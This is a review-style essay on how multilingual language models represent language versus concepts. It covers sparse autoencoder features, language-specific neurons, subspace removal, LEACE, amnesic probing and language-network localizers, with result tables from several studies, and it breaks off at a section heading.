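Removing a language's features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language, with far less effect on other languages. In some layers, removing both French features harmed French more than the separate effects of removing each one added together. Japanese was almost unaffected, but the damage sometimes spread to Spanish. In six layers, the second French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, so it was not specific to French.

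The damage is hard to interpret because the researchers measured it by how well the model predicted the next token. Predictions would get worse if the model lost its ability to produce French grammar, but also if it could still write French and lost the information that the text should be in French. The formula also removes anything that other features contribute along *d*, so the damage may not come from the French features alone.

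Deng and colleagues controlled the output language better by using the features only as detectors. Where a language's features were active, they added a steering vector computed from the average difference between two languages. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling output language in which plain difference vectors scored 84.5 and vectors built from sparse features scored 42.3, although the two used different layers. This fits Qian and Scherrer's finding that a few features may identify a language well without being enough to make the model switch to it.

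### One language, two scripts

Translations differ in grammar and vocabulary as well as spelling. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, which correspond almost exactly, so a Serbian sentence can change in spelling alone. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compares the features active at the end of 30 sentences and their variants in five Gemma 3 models. The overlap is the number of features active in both sentences divided by the number active in either. To make the overlap easier to interpret, the last column restates it assuming that each sentence has 100 active features.

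| Sentences compared | Overlap | Features in common |
|---|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in two scripts | 0.58 | 73 |
| Sentence and paraphrase in the same script | 0.54 | 70 |
| Serbian sentence and paraphrase in different scripts | 0.47 | 64 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 | 44 |
| Unrelated sentences in Serbian and English | 0.19 | 32 |

Changing the script altered the features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. But unrelated sentences also shared many features, so overlap is hard to interpret without comparing it to that baseline. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, the same sentence in two scripts had an overlap of 0.50, only slightly more than the 0.42 for unrelated sentences. In the largest, with 27 billion, the overlaps were 0.65 and 0.21. Larger models therefore seem to depend less on spelling, although Lamsiyah and colleagues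 also cite evidence of script-sensitive representations.

The two versions of a Serbian sentence have the same words and grammar, so their overlap shows that many features do not depend on spelling, but not that the features stand for concepts. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) later compared English sentences with Russian paraphrases, which differ in script, language and wording. In Gemma 3 27B, the overlap peaked at 0.57, compared with an average of 0.13 for unrelated sentences. This is stronger evidence that the shared features represent meaning. Some of them could still be grammatical, because Karne instructed the model that wrote the Russian paraphrases to preserve tense and gender.

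### Labels that fail in another language

A dictionary has too many features for people to label them all, so researchers often have a language model label each one based on the texts that activate it most. Earlier evaluations checked these labels in only one language. Karne selected features whose labels described content, such as "political leaders", and that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The table shows how often these features were inactive on another version of the same sentence.

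| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Someone who relied on that label to monitor a model would not know about this gap.

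The comparison between English and Serbian is not entirely fair, because Karne chose features that were active in English and Russian. Features chosen for being active in Serbian might fail more often in English. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is more convincing, because Karne did not use Serbian in either script to choose the features. They failed more often in Cyrillic Serbian than in Latin Serbian, even though Russian is also written in Cyrillic. Karne suggests this is because Cyrillic Serbian is rarer in training data, which is plausible, though Gemma's training data is not public.

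A model may represent a concept even when the feature for that concept is inactive. Karne looked only at the last token, and the feature could have been active earlier in the sentence. Lamsiyah and colleagues also describe *absorption*, in which a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one in some cases. A feature for Serbian sports news, for instance, might encode that the sentence is about an athlete, leaving the general athlete feature inactive.

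### Grammar transfers better between similar languages

Sparse features can also change from one training run to the next. For this reason among others, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, used *distributed alignment search*, which looks for the direction that controls one chosen property. For grammatical number, it works as follows:

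1. Take a minimal pair, such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". Call their states at the same layer and position *b* and *s*.
2. Choose a direction *a* of length 1, and replace only the part of *b* that lies along it: new state = *b* + (*a* · *s* − *a* · *b*) *a*.
3. Adjust *a* over many pairs until the model continues the singular sentence with *are* instead of *is*.
4. Apply the same direction to Italian pairs, without further training, and see whether *è* changes to *sono*.

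A search for a direction that changes the output may find one that works through a pathway the model does not normally use, as Lamsiyah and colleagues describe in one case. Testing the direction in another language is a useful check, because a direction that only promoted the English word *are* would not produce the Italian *sono*.

Boguraev and colleagues tested number agreement, the gender of pronouns, and questions such as "I know what she saw" in up to 15 languages and four models. Directions learned in one language worked significantly better in other languages than in the controls, which included the same sentences with unrelated words as the "correct" continuations. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax, for all three constructions and at every position tested. Language family predicted transfer less consistently.

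Languages that resembled many others ("hubs") both gave and received the most transfer. In the one model with public training data, a language's similarity to the others predicted transfer better than its amount of training text did, but these correlations cover only 7 to 13 languages. Similar languages also tend to share tokens and related words, so syntax may not be the only cause.

These results suggest that languages can share a mechanism to different degrees. English and Italian could share much of a mechanism for grammatical number, while English and Arabic share less of it because Arabic has a dual as well as a singular and a plural. Boguraev and colleagues note that their method could detect weaker transfer between English and Arabic but could not show how the model represents the dual.

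### Shared features with different effects

Mathematical reasoning might be more likely than grammar to use the same features in every language. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) had five small models solve school maths problems in six languages and write out their reasoning. They kept only problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages. Their autoencoders used up to 128 features at a time.

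They then took solutions to the same problem in two languages, such as German and Chinese, and found the features active in both. At the end of the German reasoning, they set these features to their activations from the Chinese solution. If the features were interchangeable, the model's next-token prediction should hardly have changed. The table gives ranges across the layers tested. Disruption is the change in next-token probabilities per swapped feature, measured as KL divergence in thousandths.

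| Model | Active features shared | Top next token changed | Disruption per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 18–63% | 8.5–25.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13–51% | 13–38% | 5.0–17.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11–62% | 17–36% | 8.1–46.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 9–18% | 3.9–18.2 |

Gemma shared the most features across languages, and swapping them changed its prediction the most. This is partly because each swap changed well over 100 features in Gemma and only about seven in Llama. The disruption per feature was similar, averaging about 14 in Gemma and 12 in Llama, so Gemma's features were no more interchangeable than Llama's, even though Gemma shared far more of them.

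Gemma's high figure is also poor evidence of shared reasoning, because even different problems shared about 90% of their features in that model. In all the models, the most consistently shared features reflected how a solution is written rather than its arithmetic, marking things such as the end of a sentence or a phrase that introduces the answer.

Bogdanov and Huang trained a second kind of autoencoder, with training that also rewarded similar features for all solutions of the same problem. This made the languages look more alike in nearly every layer. Swaps became less disruptive in all 25 Qwen layers, but in none of Gemma's 16 and only 7 of Llama's 17. Similar patterns of activity are therefore not enough to show that features are interchangeable.

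Two details make the size of the effects uncertain. Each model wrote only one solution per problem in each language, so the researchers could not measure how disruptive it is to swap features between two different German solutions. They also trained the autoencoders on rescaled activations but did most of the swaps without rescaling. When they repeated some swaps with rescaling, the Qwen results held, but those for layers with little sharing were less stable.

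A feature can have different effects in two languages even if its direction and activation are the same, because later layers combine it with other features. Suppose *s* is the activation of a feature for largeness, *f* is the activation of a feature for French, and a later neuron that promotes *grand* computes

output = max(0, *s* + *f* − 3)

In a French prompt with *s* = 2 and *f* = 2, the output is 1, and ablating the largeness feature reduces it to 0. In an English prompt with *s* = 2 and *f* = 0, the output is 0 with or without the feature. Haiku's largeness features seem to work somewhat like this, since they promote *large* directly but rely more on other features to produce the French word.

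Backup features can have the same result. If English has a second feature that also carries the concept, ablating the shared one may not affect the answer in English but ruin it in Serbian. A feature's normal strength can also differ between languages. An activation of 5 might be ordinary in English and extreme in Chinese, so copying it across could disrupt the model even if the feature represents the same concept in both.

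## Removing what marks a particular language

If a model represents concepts separately from the language it is using, researchers should be able to remove whatever marks the language and leave the concepts intact. They have tried this with neurons and with directions in the residual stream. It is fairly easy to make a model change language this way, but much harder to show that an edit removed all the information about the language, or that it removed nothing else.

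### Neurons active in few languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a widely used way to choose the neurons. They ran models on Wikipedia text in up to seven languages and recorded how often each MLP neuron had an activation above zero. If *pₖ* is the share of tokens in language *k* on which a neuron is active, its score is the entropy of these shares, rescaled to add up to one:

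*qₖ* = *pₖ* / (sum of *p* over all languages)

entropy = −(sum over languages *k* of *qₖ* · ln *qₖ*)

A neuron that is active in only one language has an entropy of zero. One that is equally active in every language has the highest possible entropy, which for three languages is ln 3, or about 1.10. Here are four invented neurons:

| Neuron | French | Chinese | Japanese | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
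| A | 72% | 4% | 4% | 0.39 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |
| C | 0% | 60% | 60% | 0.69 |
| D | 0.9% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.39 |

For neuron A, the rescaled shares are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, so the entropy is −(0.90 · ln 0.90 + 2 · 0.05 · ln 0.05) = 0.39. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. Neuron D's entropy is as low as A's although D is hardly ever active, a problem that *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) also points out. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues required each neuron to be active on a minimum share of tokens in at least one language, which was 51.5% for Llama 2 70B.

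Neuron C responds to two languages, but the method still counts a shared neuron as specific to each of its languages if its entropy is below a cutoff, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applied the score to programming languages, describes it as highly dependent on the cutoffs.

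When Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero, the model became worse at predicting text, mainly in the language those neurons were selected for. They also had GPT-4 grade Llama 2 70B's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. Without the Chinese neurons, the average grade for Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46, compared with 4.18 after removing random neurons. The average for French answers also fell, from 4.19 to 3.56. Raising the Indonesian neurons to their usual level for Indonesian text increased the share of answers in Indonesian from 40% to 99%.

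Most of the selected neurons were near the two ends of the model. Of the roughly 23,000 selected in Llama 2 70B, around 7,000 were in the second layer and more than 1,000 were in each of the last four. Layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. This fits the evidence from sparse features that languages share the most in the middle layers.

### The missing English neurons

English had only 836 language-specific neurons in Llama 2 70B, while each of the other six languages had about 5,000 or 6,000. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model's dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found the same pattern in other models and suggests that heavy training on English leads to broader features spread over more of the network.

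Part of the shortage comes from the score, which treats every negative activation as inactive. A neuron's activation could be mildly negative in most languages and strongly negative in English, and the score would not detect the difference. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* therefore compares the full range of activations. For each neuron, the method measures how much the activation distributions of each pair of languages overlap, then splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least. It selects the neuron if even the most similar pair of languages from different groups has little overlap.

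In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the English neurons chosen by entropy did not measurably harm the model's English. Ablating those chosen by the new method reduced the probability of the correct next token in English to a geometric average of about 23% of its usual value, so the model had neurons that mattered specifically for English.

The new method linked 93% of the neurons it associated with Chinese to at least one other language, usually Japanese. Ablating the few Chinese-only neurons hardly affected Chinese, but ablating those linked to both Chinese and Japanese reduced the probability of the correct token to about 29% in Chinese and 40% in Japanese. These neurons may respond to the many characters the two languages share.

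### How to rank a neuron's importance

English was also the difficult case in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, which audited 17 models. Ablating Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model. Only five models showed a full double dissociation, in which ablating English neurons also hurt English significantly more than Chinese. In the other 12, the difference between the two languages after ablating English neurons was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

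The researchers ranked neurons by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the loss, the rate at which the model's prediction error changes with that activation. The product estimates how much the error would change without the neuron. They repeated the test in nine of the models, this time ranking neurons by how much more active each was in one language than in the other.

The two rankings can disagree. A neuron with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 has an estimated importance of 0.1, while one with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.5 has an importance of 0.5. When the researchers ranked neurons by activation, the effect was significant in seven of the nine models for English and also in seven for Chinese, where the two exceptions were Qwen models. The weak English result therefore depends on how neurons are ranked and is not a stable fact about how models process English.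 The audit does support the more modest conclusion that most models have some neurons whose removal hurts one of these languages more than the other.

Chinese and English are also written differently, so a neuron that distinguishes them might respond to characters rather than to the language.

### Script or language?

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests this by rewriting text from languages such as Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. The words and grammar stay the same, so units that mark Hindi as a language should respond to both versions. The paper uses the entropy score to select neurons and sparse features separately for each version.

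The overlap between the two selections was typically below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing only the accents from the romanised text changed most of the units again. Romanised Hindi also shared almost no units with English, so the model was not processing it as English. The pattern persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate romanised text well, so a failure to understand the text does not alone explain it.

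Shuffling the words in each sentence made much less difference. For languages with a distinctive script, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap with the original units was often above 0.7. Verma and colleagues conclude that the units depend on script more than on linguistic structure. An example from Tang and colleagues also suggests this. After they removed the neurons for Simplified Chinese, Llama 2 answered a question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. If those neurons were for Chinese in general, removing them should have affected both scripts.

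However, shuffling a sentence preserves its vocabulary as well as its script, and romanising it changes the model's input tokens. The units may therefore respond to familiar words or tokens rather than to the script itself. The experiment is better evidence that the units ignore word order than that they represent script.

These results are compatible with Karne's finding that a Serbian sentence activates many of the same sparse features in Latin and Cyrillic letters. Karne compared all the active features, while Verma and colleagues compared only units selected for being active in few languages. A feature for lemons that responds in every language and script would have a high entropy, so it would not be in either of their selections. The part of the model that marks the language changes with the script, but the concepts may stay the same. Verma and colleagues also found that the units common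 to both scripts carried the most information about a language's family, grammar and sounds.

They then replaced the activations of neurons selected only for Hindi in its own script with the average for English text. In Llama 3.2 1B, this reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to 31% of its normal value, but the model had switched to fluent English. Replacing the activations of neurons common to both scripts changed its perplexity by only 5%. In Llama 3 8B, replacing those of the Hindi-script neurons multiplied perplexity by 7.74. The results from the smaller model show that perplexity can improve because a model has changed language, which is also the main difficulty in interpreting edits to the residual stream.

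### Subtracting a language subspace

If many neurons each carry a little information about the language, it may be easier to remove the directions that they form together. A common way to estimate such a *language subspace* is as follows:

1. Run the model on the same problems in several languages, and save the residual stream at the last token in one layer.
2. Average the saved states for each language. Because the problems are the same, their content should largely cancel out when the averages are compared.
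3. Subtract what the averages have in common, and find the few directions that best account for the remaining differences. Make these directions the columns of a matrix *U*, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others.
4. Remove some or all of what a new state *h* has along these directions:

*h*′ = *h* − λ*UU*ᵀ*h*

This edit works like Deng and colleagues' formula, but on several directions at once instead of a single sparse feature. If λ is 1, the edit removes the state's entire component along these directions. If λ is 0.3, 70% of the component remains, and a negative λ makes it stronger. Eleven languages give at most ten directions, because two points differ along one direction, three points along at most two, and so on.

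Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, used this method to test whether information about the language interferes with reasoning. They subtracted the subspace in the middle layers and added it back in higher layers, so that the model would still answer in the language of the question. They tried this in ten open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest gains in average accuracy among the ten models.

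| Test | Languages | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school maths problems) | 11 | 0.5 to 3.5 points |
| XWinograd (common-sense reasoning) | 5 | 1.0 to 5.9 points |
| M-MMLU (questions needing knowledge) | 8 | 0.5 to 4.0 points |

Average accuracy rose in every model on every test. In another experiment with three models, removing more of the subspace made maths answers more accurate, while strengthening it made them less accurate. For Qwen2.5 3B, the edit raised accuracy on MGSM from 55.8% to 59.0%, nearly as much as reinforcement learning on maths problems, which reached 60.3%.

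Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning and language are separable. A simpler explanation is that the edit makes the model work in English, where it reasons better. Their results give some support to this explanation. When they applied the edit without restoring the language later, the states for other languages moved towards the English ones, even in a Qwen model trained heavily on Chinese, and the model increasingly answered in English.

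A shift towards English cannot explain every gain, because accuracy on the English version of XWinograd also rose in nine of the ten models. Information about the language might interfere with reasoning even in English, as Zhao and colleagues would predict. Some of the improvement could also come from how they tuned the edit. Their released code sets the edit's strength separately for each language by comparing accuracy and fidelity across a range of settings, although it is unclear whether this version produced the published results. If they used the same problems to choose the settings and to measure the gain, some of the measured gain would be due to chance.

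### Right answers in the wrong language

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, counted an answer as a success only if it was both correct and in the language of the problem. They tried 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5 7B, varying the subspace, the number of directions and the size of the change, or dose. The share of answers in the right language is the *response-language fidelity*. These are the results on MGSM without any edit, with the edit that gave the most correct answers, and with the edit that gave the most answers meeting both conditions:

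| Edit | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, half dose | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction, full dose | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

Subtracting ten directions improved accuracy by about three points, but almost a fifth of the answers were no longer in the right language, which made the model less useful to someone who wanted an answer in Thai. Subtracting one direction gained 1.60 points on the combined measure. Punglia and colleagues chose that edit using the same problems they tested it on, so the gain needs confirmation on new ones.

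The limit of 512 tokens per answer may also have affected the scores. Without any edit, 79% of Telugu answers and 37% of Bengali answers reached the limit. The same solution generally takes fewer tokens in English, so a model that switches to English could get more problems right just by finishing more answers.

These results do not refute the fidelity gains that Zhao and colleagues reported, because the two studies tested the edit under quite different conditions. For the same model, Zhao and colleagues found that fidelity rose from 79.75% to 84.44% and accuracy rose by 0.94 points. They tuned the edit for each language, whereas Punglia and colleagues used one procedure for all languages and included worked examples in the language of the problem. The unedited model's fidelity was also 20 points higher in the later study. The three Qwen3 models that Zhao and colleagues tested had little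 fidelity to lose, since they answered only about 27% of the MGSM problems in the right language, with or without the edit.

Punglia and colleagues produced similar gains in accuracy without changing any activations. They left each problem in its original language but gave the worked examples, and the cue to answer, in English or Chinese. In Qwen2.5, the English version raised accuracy by 1.78 points and reduced fidelity by 64.71, while the Chinese version raised accuracy by 3.42 points and reduced fidelity by 95.45. Chinese examples slightly lowered accuracy in two of the other models, but the Qwen2.5 results show that changing the language a model works in can improve accuracy by this much.

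The language that helps a model solve a problem is at least partly separable from the language of its answer. When Punglia and colleagues gave the model GLM-Z1 English examples and told it to answer in the language of the problem, it got 74.62% right, compared with 70.76% with examples in the problem's language. Its fidelity to that language also rose, from 94.53% to 97.02%. The model may still have reasoned in English words, so the result only shows a separation between particular languages.

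### What a projection leaves behind

Zhao and colleagues also assume that subtracting the subspace removes the information about language. Punglia and colleagues tested this with a linear probe that identified the language from the original states with 100% accuracy. After they projected out ten directions in a middle layer, the same probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% in three of four models. But a new probe trained on the edited states was more than 99.7% accurate in every setting. The edit had removed directions that the first probe used, but the remaining directions still contained enough information to identify the language.

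The old probe's failure is weak evidence that those directions were specific to language. Punglia and colleagues also projected out the ten directions along which activations varied most, which they had found without language labels. This reduced the old probe's accuracy by a similar amount in the same three models, while removing random directions had no effect.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, had already developed a stricter procedure:

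1. Train a linear probe to predict a property from the model's states.
2. Project out the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Give the edited states to the part of the model that predicts words, and measure how much worse its predictions become.

They tested properties of English grammar in BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The last three columns give the percentage of hidden words that BERT predicted correctly.

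| Property removed | Original probe accuracy | Directions removed | Before | After | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 84.4% | 240 | 57.0% | 33.3% | 54.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 35 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 57.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 71.2% | 820 | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

A probe could read both parts of speech and phrase starts from BERT's states, but only the removal of part-of-speech information did much harm to the model's performance. The model evidently made little use of information about phrase starts at that stage. The method has a weakness, which appeared with grammatical relations. Erasing them took 820 removals, more than the 768 dimensions in BERT's states, so nothing was left and the random control did just as much damage.

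To check that they had not removed too much, Elazar and colleagues also gave the model back the correct label for the property and trained its word predictor to use it. For parts of speech, accuracy rose above its original level because of the extra information and training. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 20.5%.

### Making the averages equal

Training one probe after another can remove far more than necessary. *LEACE* (2023) avoids this by proving exactly what a removal has to achieve. No linear probe can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average state. To hide the language from all linear probes, a researcher therefore has to make the average the same for French, Chinese and every other language. LEACE is the smallest edit of its kind that does so:

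*x*′ = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − μ)

Here μ is the average of all states. *W* rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the directions that distinguish the languages after this rescaling, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling.

A small example shows how this differs from an ordinary projection. Suppose each state has two coordinates:

(language + topic, topic)

Language is 1 for French and −1 for Chinese, and the two languages are equally common. Topic varies around zero in the same way in both. A French state with a topic value of 3 is then (4, 3).

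The average is (1, 0) for French and (−1, 0) for Chinese, so the averages differ only in the first coordinate. An ordinary projection sets that coordinate to zero, which also removes the topic information in it and gives (0, 3). LEACE uses the correlation between the coordinates to subtract only the 1 that comes from the language, which gives (3, 3). Both edits make the averages equal, but the projection would do more harm to a later layer that reads the topic from the first coordinate.

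In practice, LEACE and a projection based on class averages can perform about equally well. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared both with the repeated probes that Elazar and colleagues used. With repeated probes, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property in two of three cases. This never happened with the other two methods.

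The theorem also helps explain why the new probes of Punglia and colleagues succeeded. They estimated the ten directions from machine-translated competition problems, and projecting out all ten makes the averages of the eleven languages equal on those problems. But they trained and tested their probes on professionally translated school problems, where the averages must still have differed, since a linear probe could not have worked otherwise. The directions that mark a language in one set of texts are evidently not the only ones that mark it in another. A weaker edit, with λ below 1, does not remove the information even from the competition problems, because it shrinks the differences between the averages without making them zero.

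*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that some classifiers can still identify the language when the averages are equal. If French states had a value of either 3 or −3 along some direction and Chinese states had a value of 0, both averages could be zero, but a nonlinear classifier could tell the languages apart by the distance from zero. A transformer's layers are also nonlinear, so the model might do the same. *LEACE* proposes editing every layer in turn, which would remove linear information again if a later layer restored it.

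### Can one language change without the others?

Removing French sparse features sometimes damaged Spanish too, and such damage would make even a perfect removal of French hard to interpret. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Language Representations Interact* using *causal separability*. Two properties are causally separable if either can be changed without affecting the other. For example, replacing *king* with *queen* changes only its gender, and replacing it with the French *roi* changes only its language.

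The researchers took eight languages, four Germanic and four Romance, which form 28 pairs. For each pair, they calculated the average difference between the model's output vectors for words and their translations. They then compared two such directions, *a* and *b*, using

*a*ᵀΣ⁻¹*b*

where Σ describes how the output vectors for the whole vocabulary vary together. Dividing out this variation serves a similar purpose to the rescaling in LEACE. A result near zero means that the directions are at right angles after the adjustment, as they should be if the two properties are separable.

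In Qwen3 4B, most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly perpendicular. This is weak evidence on its own, because directions in a space with thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway. The exceptions are more informative because they follow the similarities between languages. For instance, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly distinguished French text from Spanish text, whereas the direction from male to female did not. Within each family, the four languages were arranged roughly like the corners of a tetrahedron, with more similar languages closer together.

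Adding a language direction changed the model's next-word scores but gave only limited control over which language it wrote in. The directions came from single-token words at the model's output, so the study cannot show whether the middle layers are organised in the same way. All eight languages use the Latin alphabet, so the study also cannot show what happens when the script differs between languages. Only three of the 31 contrasts were about something other than language, so the results are much stronger evidence on how separable languages are from each other than on how separable they are from concepts.

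## Switching off units selected for language in general

The edits described so far remove features specific to one language, such as French or Chinese. To separate thought from language in general, researchers have to find the parts of a model that handle language of any kind, disable them, and test what the model can still do. Neuroscientists find such parts of the brain with a localizer, and *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to language models.

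### Sentences and non-words

AlKhamissi and colleagues took their material from the brain studies: 240 English sentences of 12 words each, and 240 strings of 12 invented words, such as "ot momp vo detlerence". The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on every sentence and string, and record the residual stream at the last token after each layer. Each number in it counts as a *unit*, so Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, has 131,072 units.
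2. For each unit, compare the size of its activation on sentences and on non-words, ignoring the sign: *t* = (mean on sentences − mean on non-words) / (standard error of the difference).
3. Select the units with the highest *t*, up to 1% of the total.
4. Set the selected units to zero and test the model. Do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen units, and average over three random draws.

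They did this in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, and GLUE is a mixed set of tasks on understanding sentences. These are the average scores of the ten models:

| Units set to zero | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 82.7% | 56.5% |
| 0.125%, selected | 62.8% | 71.7% | 48.5% |
| 1%, selected | 34.4% | 58.7% | 41.3% |
| 1%, random | 78.0% | 80.8% | 54.0% |

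Switching off the selected 1% of units removed most of the models' grammatical ability as measured by BLiMP, where guessing would score 50%. Mistral 7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so with a random 1% of its units switched off. With the selected units switched off, it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

The selected units also behaved somewhat like the brain's language network on new material. They responded most to sentences, and less to scrambled words or "Jabberwocky" sentences, which have real grammar but invented content words. They responded weakly to equations and C++ code. A small number of them predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did, but this advantage was not significant when the researchers used 0.5% of the units or more.

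The function of these units is less clear. A sentence has grammar, familiar words and a subject matter, and a string of non-words has none of these. A unit that tracks what a passage is about could therefore be selected as easily as one that tracks verb agreement. Models also split invented words into fragments, and AlKhamissi and colleagues cut each input to 12 tokens, so the last token of a non-word string was often a piece of a word. The units' weak response to code suggests that they do more than detect odd tokens, but comparing sentences with non-words cannot separate linguistic processing from conceptual representation.

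Switching off language units also cannot show that thought survives the loss of language. As AlKhamissi and colleagues point out, a model without these units cannot understand its input, so it fails any task posed in words. Researchers can test people with aphasia without words, by showing them a chessboard or a sum. In an article from EPFL, AlKhamissi likened the ablation to stroke damage and proposed a similar test for models that accept images, which would check whether they can still identify objects or reason about mathematics when they can no longer read. Han and colleagues have since reported a double dissociation between language and reasoning, so it may be possible to test this without images.

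GLUE scores fell much more for judging sentence acceptability and sentiment than for two tasks that involve inference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still judge both acceptability and sentiment after Gurnee and colleagues removed its most active lens directions, an edit that ruined its multi-step reasoning. The two results don't establish a double dissociation, because they come from different models and very different edits. The average GLUE score was also only 56.5% before any damage, so scores on some of the inference tasks may have had little room to fall.

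### Localizers for reasoning and for other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried the localizers for two other brain networks, this time in ten instruction-tuned models. For the multiple demand network, they compared hard sums such as 151 + 192 with easy ones such as 7 + 15. For *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, they compared ten stories about someone with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or text. The second set also involves inaccurate representations of the world, but not people's beliefs.

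Ablating 1% of units chosen with the arithmetic localizer reduced average accuracy on MATH, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, from 37.5% to 34.3%. Ablating random units reduced it to 35.7%. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Test | Intact | Selected units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 Mini | Maths | 40.3% | 32.1% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Maths | 48.8% | 39.8% | 39.4% |
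| Mistral 7B | False beliefs | 79.2% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | False beliefs | 50.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | False beliefs | 81.8% | 77.1% | 46.9% |

Phi seems to have specialised units for maths, but on false-belief problems, damaging random units did as much harm as damaging the selected ones. In Qwen2.5 3B, damaging random units lowered the false-belief score by 35 points, compared with only five for the selected units. AlKhamissi and colleagues count three models with specialised reasoning units and four with specialised social units. One of the three, Llama 2 13B, got only 29.4% of the maths problems right before any damage, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so it is a poor model in which to look for a mathematical network.

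### A few very large activations

Hanna and colleagues, who compared circuits instead, raised the more basic objection that a localizer based on differences tends to select units whose activations are far larger than the rest. Setting these units to zero damages everything the model does, so the loss of grammar would be one effect of general damage.

The value of *t* does not favour large activations as such, since multiplying all of a unit's activations by 100 leaves it unchanged. But an outlier can reach a high *t* with a difference that is tiny compared with its usual activation. Here are two invented units, each measured on 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words:

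| | Mean on sentences | Mean on non-words | Standard deviation | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 204 | 200 | 4 | 11 |
| Ordinary unit | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 11 |

The localizer ranks the two units equally, but only 4 of the outlier's activation of 204 is related to sentences. The other 200 is present for any input. Zeroing this unit does harm mostly through the value it inserts rather than the information it removes, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

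Removing the outlier would also distort the other numbers in the vector, because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer. If the other 4,095 numbers each have a size of about 1, the vector has a length of about 214 with the outlier and 64 without it. After rescaling, each of those numbers would therefore be more than three times its normal size.

Some of AlKhamissi and colleagues' results fit this account. Zeroing just 46 units in Gemma 2B reduced its SyntaxGym score from 80.2% to 38.2%, while zeroing 163 units in Llama 3.1 8B had no effect on its score. Gemma 2B was also the only model in which zeroing a random 1% of units seriously harmed grammar, lowering the SyntaxGym score by 14 points. That could happen if some random draws included an outlier. A very concentrated language network would also explain the drop from zeroing 46 units, but not the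 harm from zeroing random ones.

One could answer the objection by setting each selected unit to its average activation over ordinary text. The outlier above would stay near 200, so the model would lose only the information about sentences. One could also compare the selected units with random units whose activations are equally large. AlKhamissi and colleagues did neither, nor did the three later localizer studies below, although one came close.

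### Units for grammatical rules

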